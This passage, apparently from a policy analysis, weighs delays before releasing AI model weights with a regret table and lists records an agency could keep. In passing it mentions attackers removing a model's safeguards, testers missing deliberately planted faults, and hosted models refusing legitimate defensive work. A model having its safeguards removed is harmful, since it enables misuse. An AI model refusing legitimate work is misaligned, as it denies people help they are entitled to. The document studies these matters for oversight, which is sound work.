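|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $942 million |
| 30 days | $72 million | $113 million |
| 90 days | $244 million | $39 million |
| 180 days | $447 million | $229 million |

The 30-day delay has the smallest worst-case regret of the four options, although it isn't the best choice at either probability. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay when nobody can agree on the probability. But like Commey's shares, the result has the weakness of depending on the ends of the range. If the probability were at most 0.3%, publishing at once would have the smallest worst-case regret. And if an analyst may assume any level of harm, however remote, the method can justify a delay of almost any length.

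### What an agency should record

The first estimates will contain many guesses, but later ones can contain fewer. Dudley (2023), in comments on the draft revision of Circular A-4, asked for more guidance on designing regulations so that governments can evaluate the results and learn from them. Commey similarly argues that without records kept from the start, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never led to any protection. Commey also recommends reviewing a release decision when comparable foreign weights appear, the cost of running models falls sharply, someone removes the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the fixes they promised.

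An agency that imposed a delay could replace most of the guesses in the worked example by recording:

- **Dates:** when the developer finished the model, opened hosted access and published the weights, and when hospitals, small firms and other users could actually run them.
- **Users' alternatives:** what a sample of intended users did during the wait, what it cost them, and how soon they adopted the new weights.
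- **Testing:** how many days testers had full access, when they found each serious fault, how many deliberately planted faults they missed, and how many of their warnings proved false.
- **Decisions:** whether the developer fixed the fault, withheld the weights or published anyway.
- **Defenders:** who received early access, when each fix was ready, what share of users had installed it by publication day, and how often hosted models refused legitimate defensive work.
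- **Attackers:** when comparable weights became available elsewhere, how much it cost to remove the model's safeguards, and whether an older model could have done the same harm in each confirmed case of misuse.
- **Forecasts:** the agency's own estimates before each review, so that it can measure its errors and correct the next estimate.
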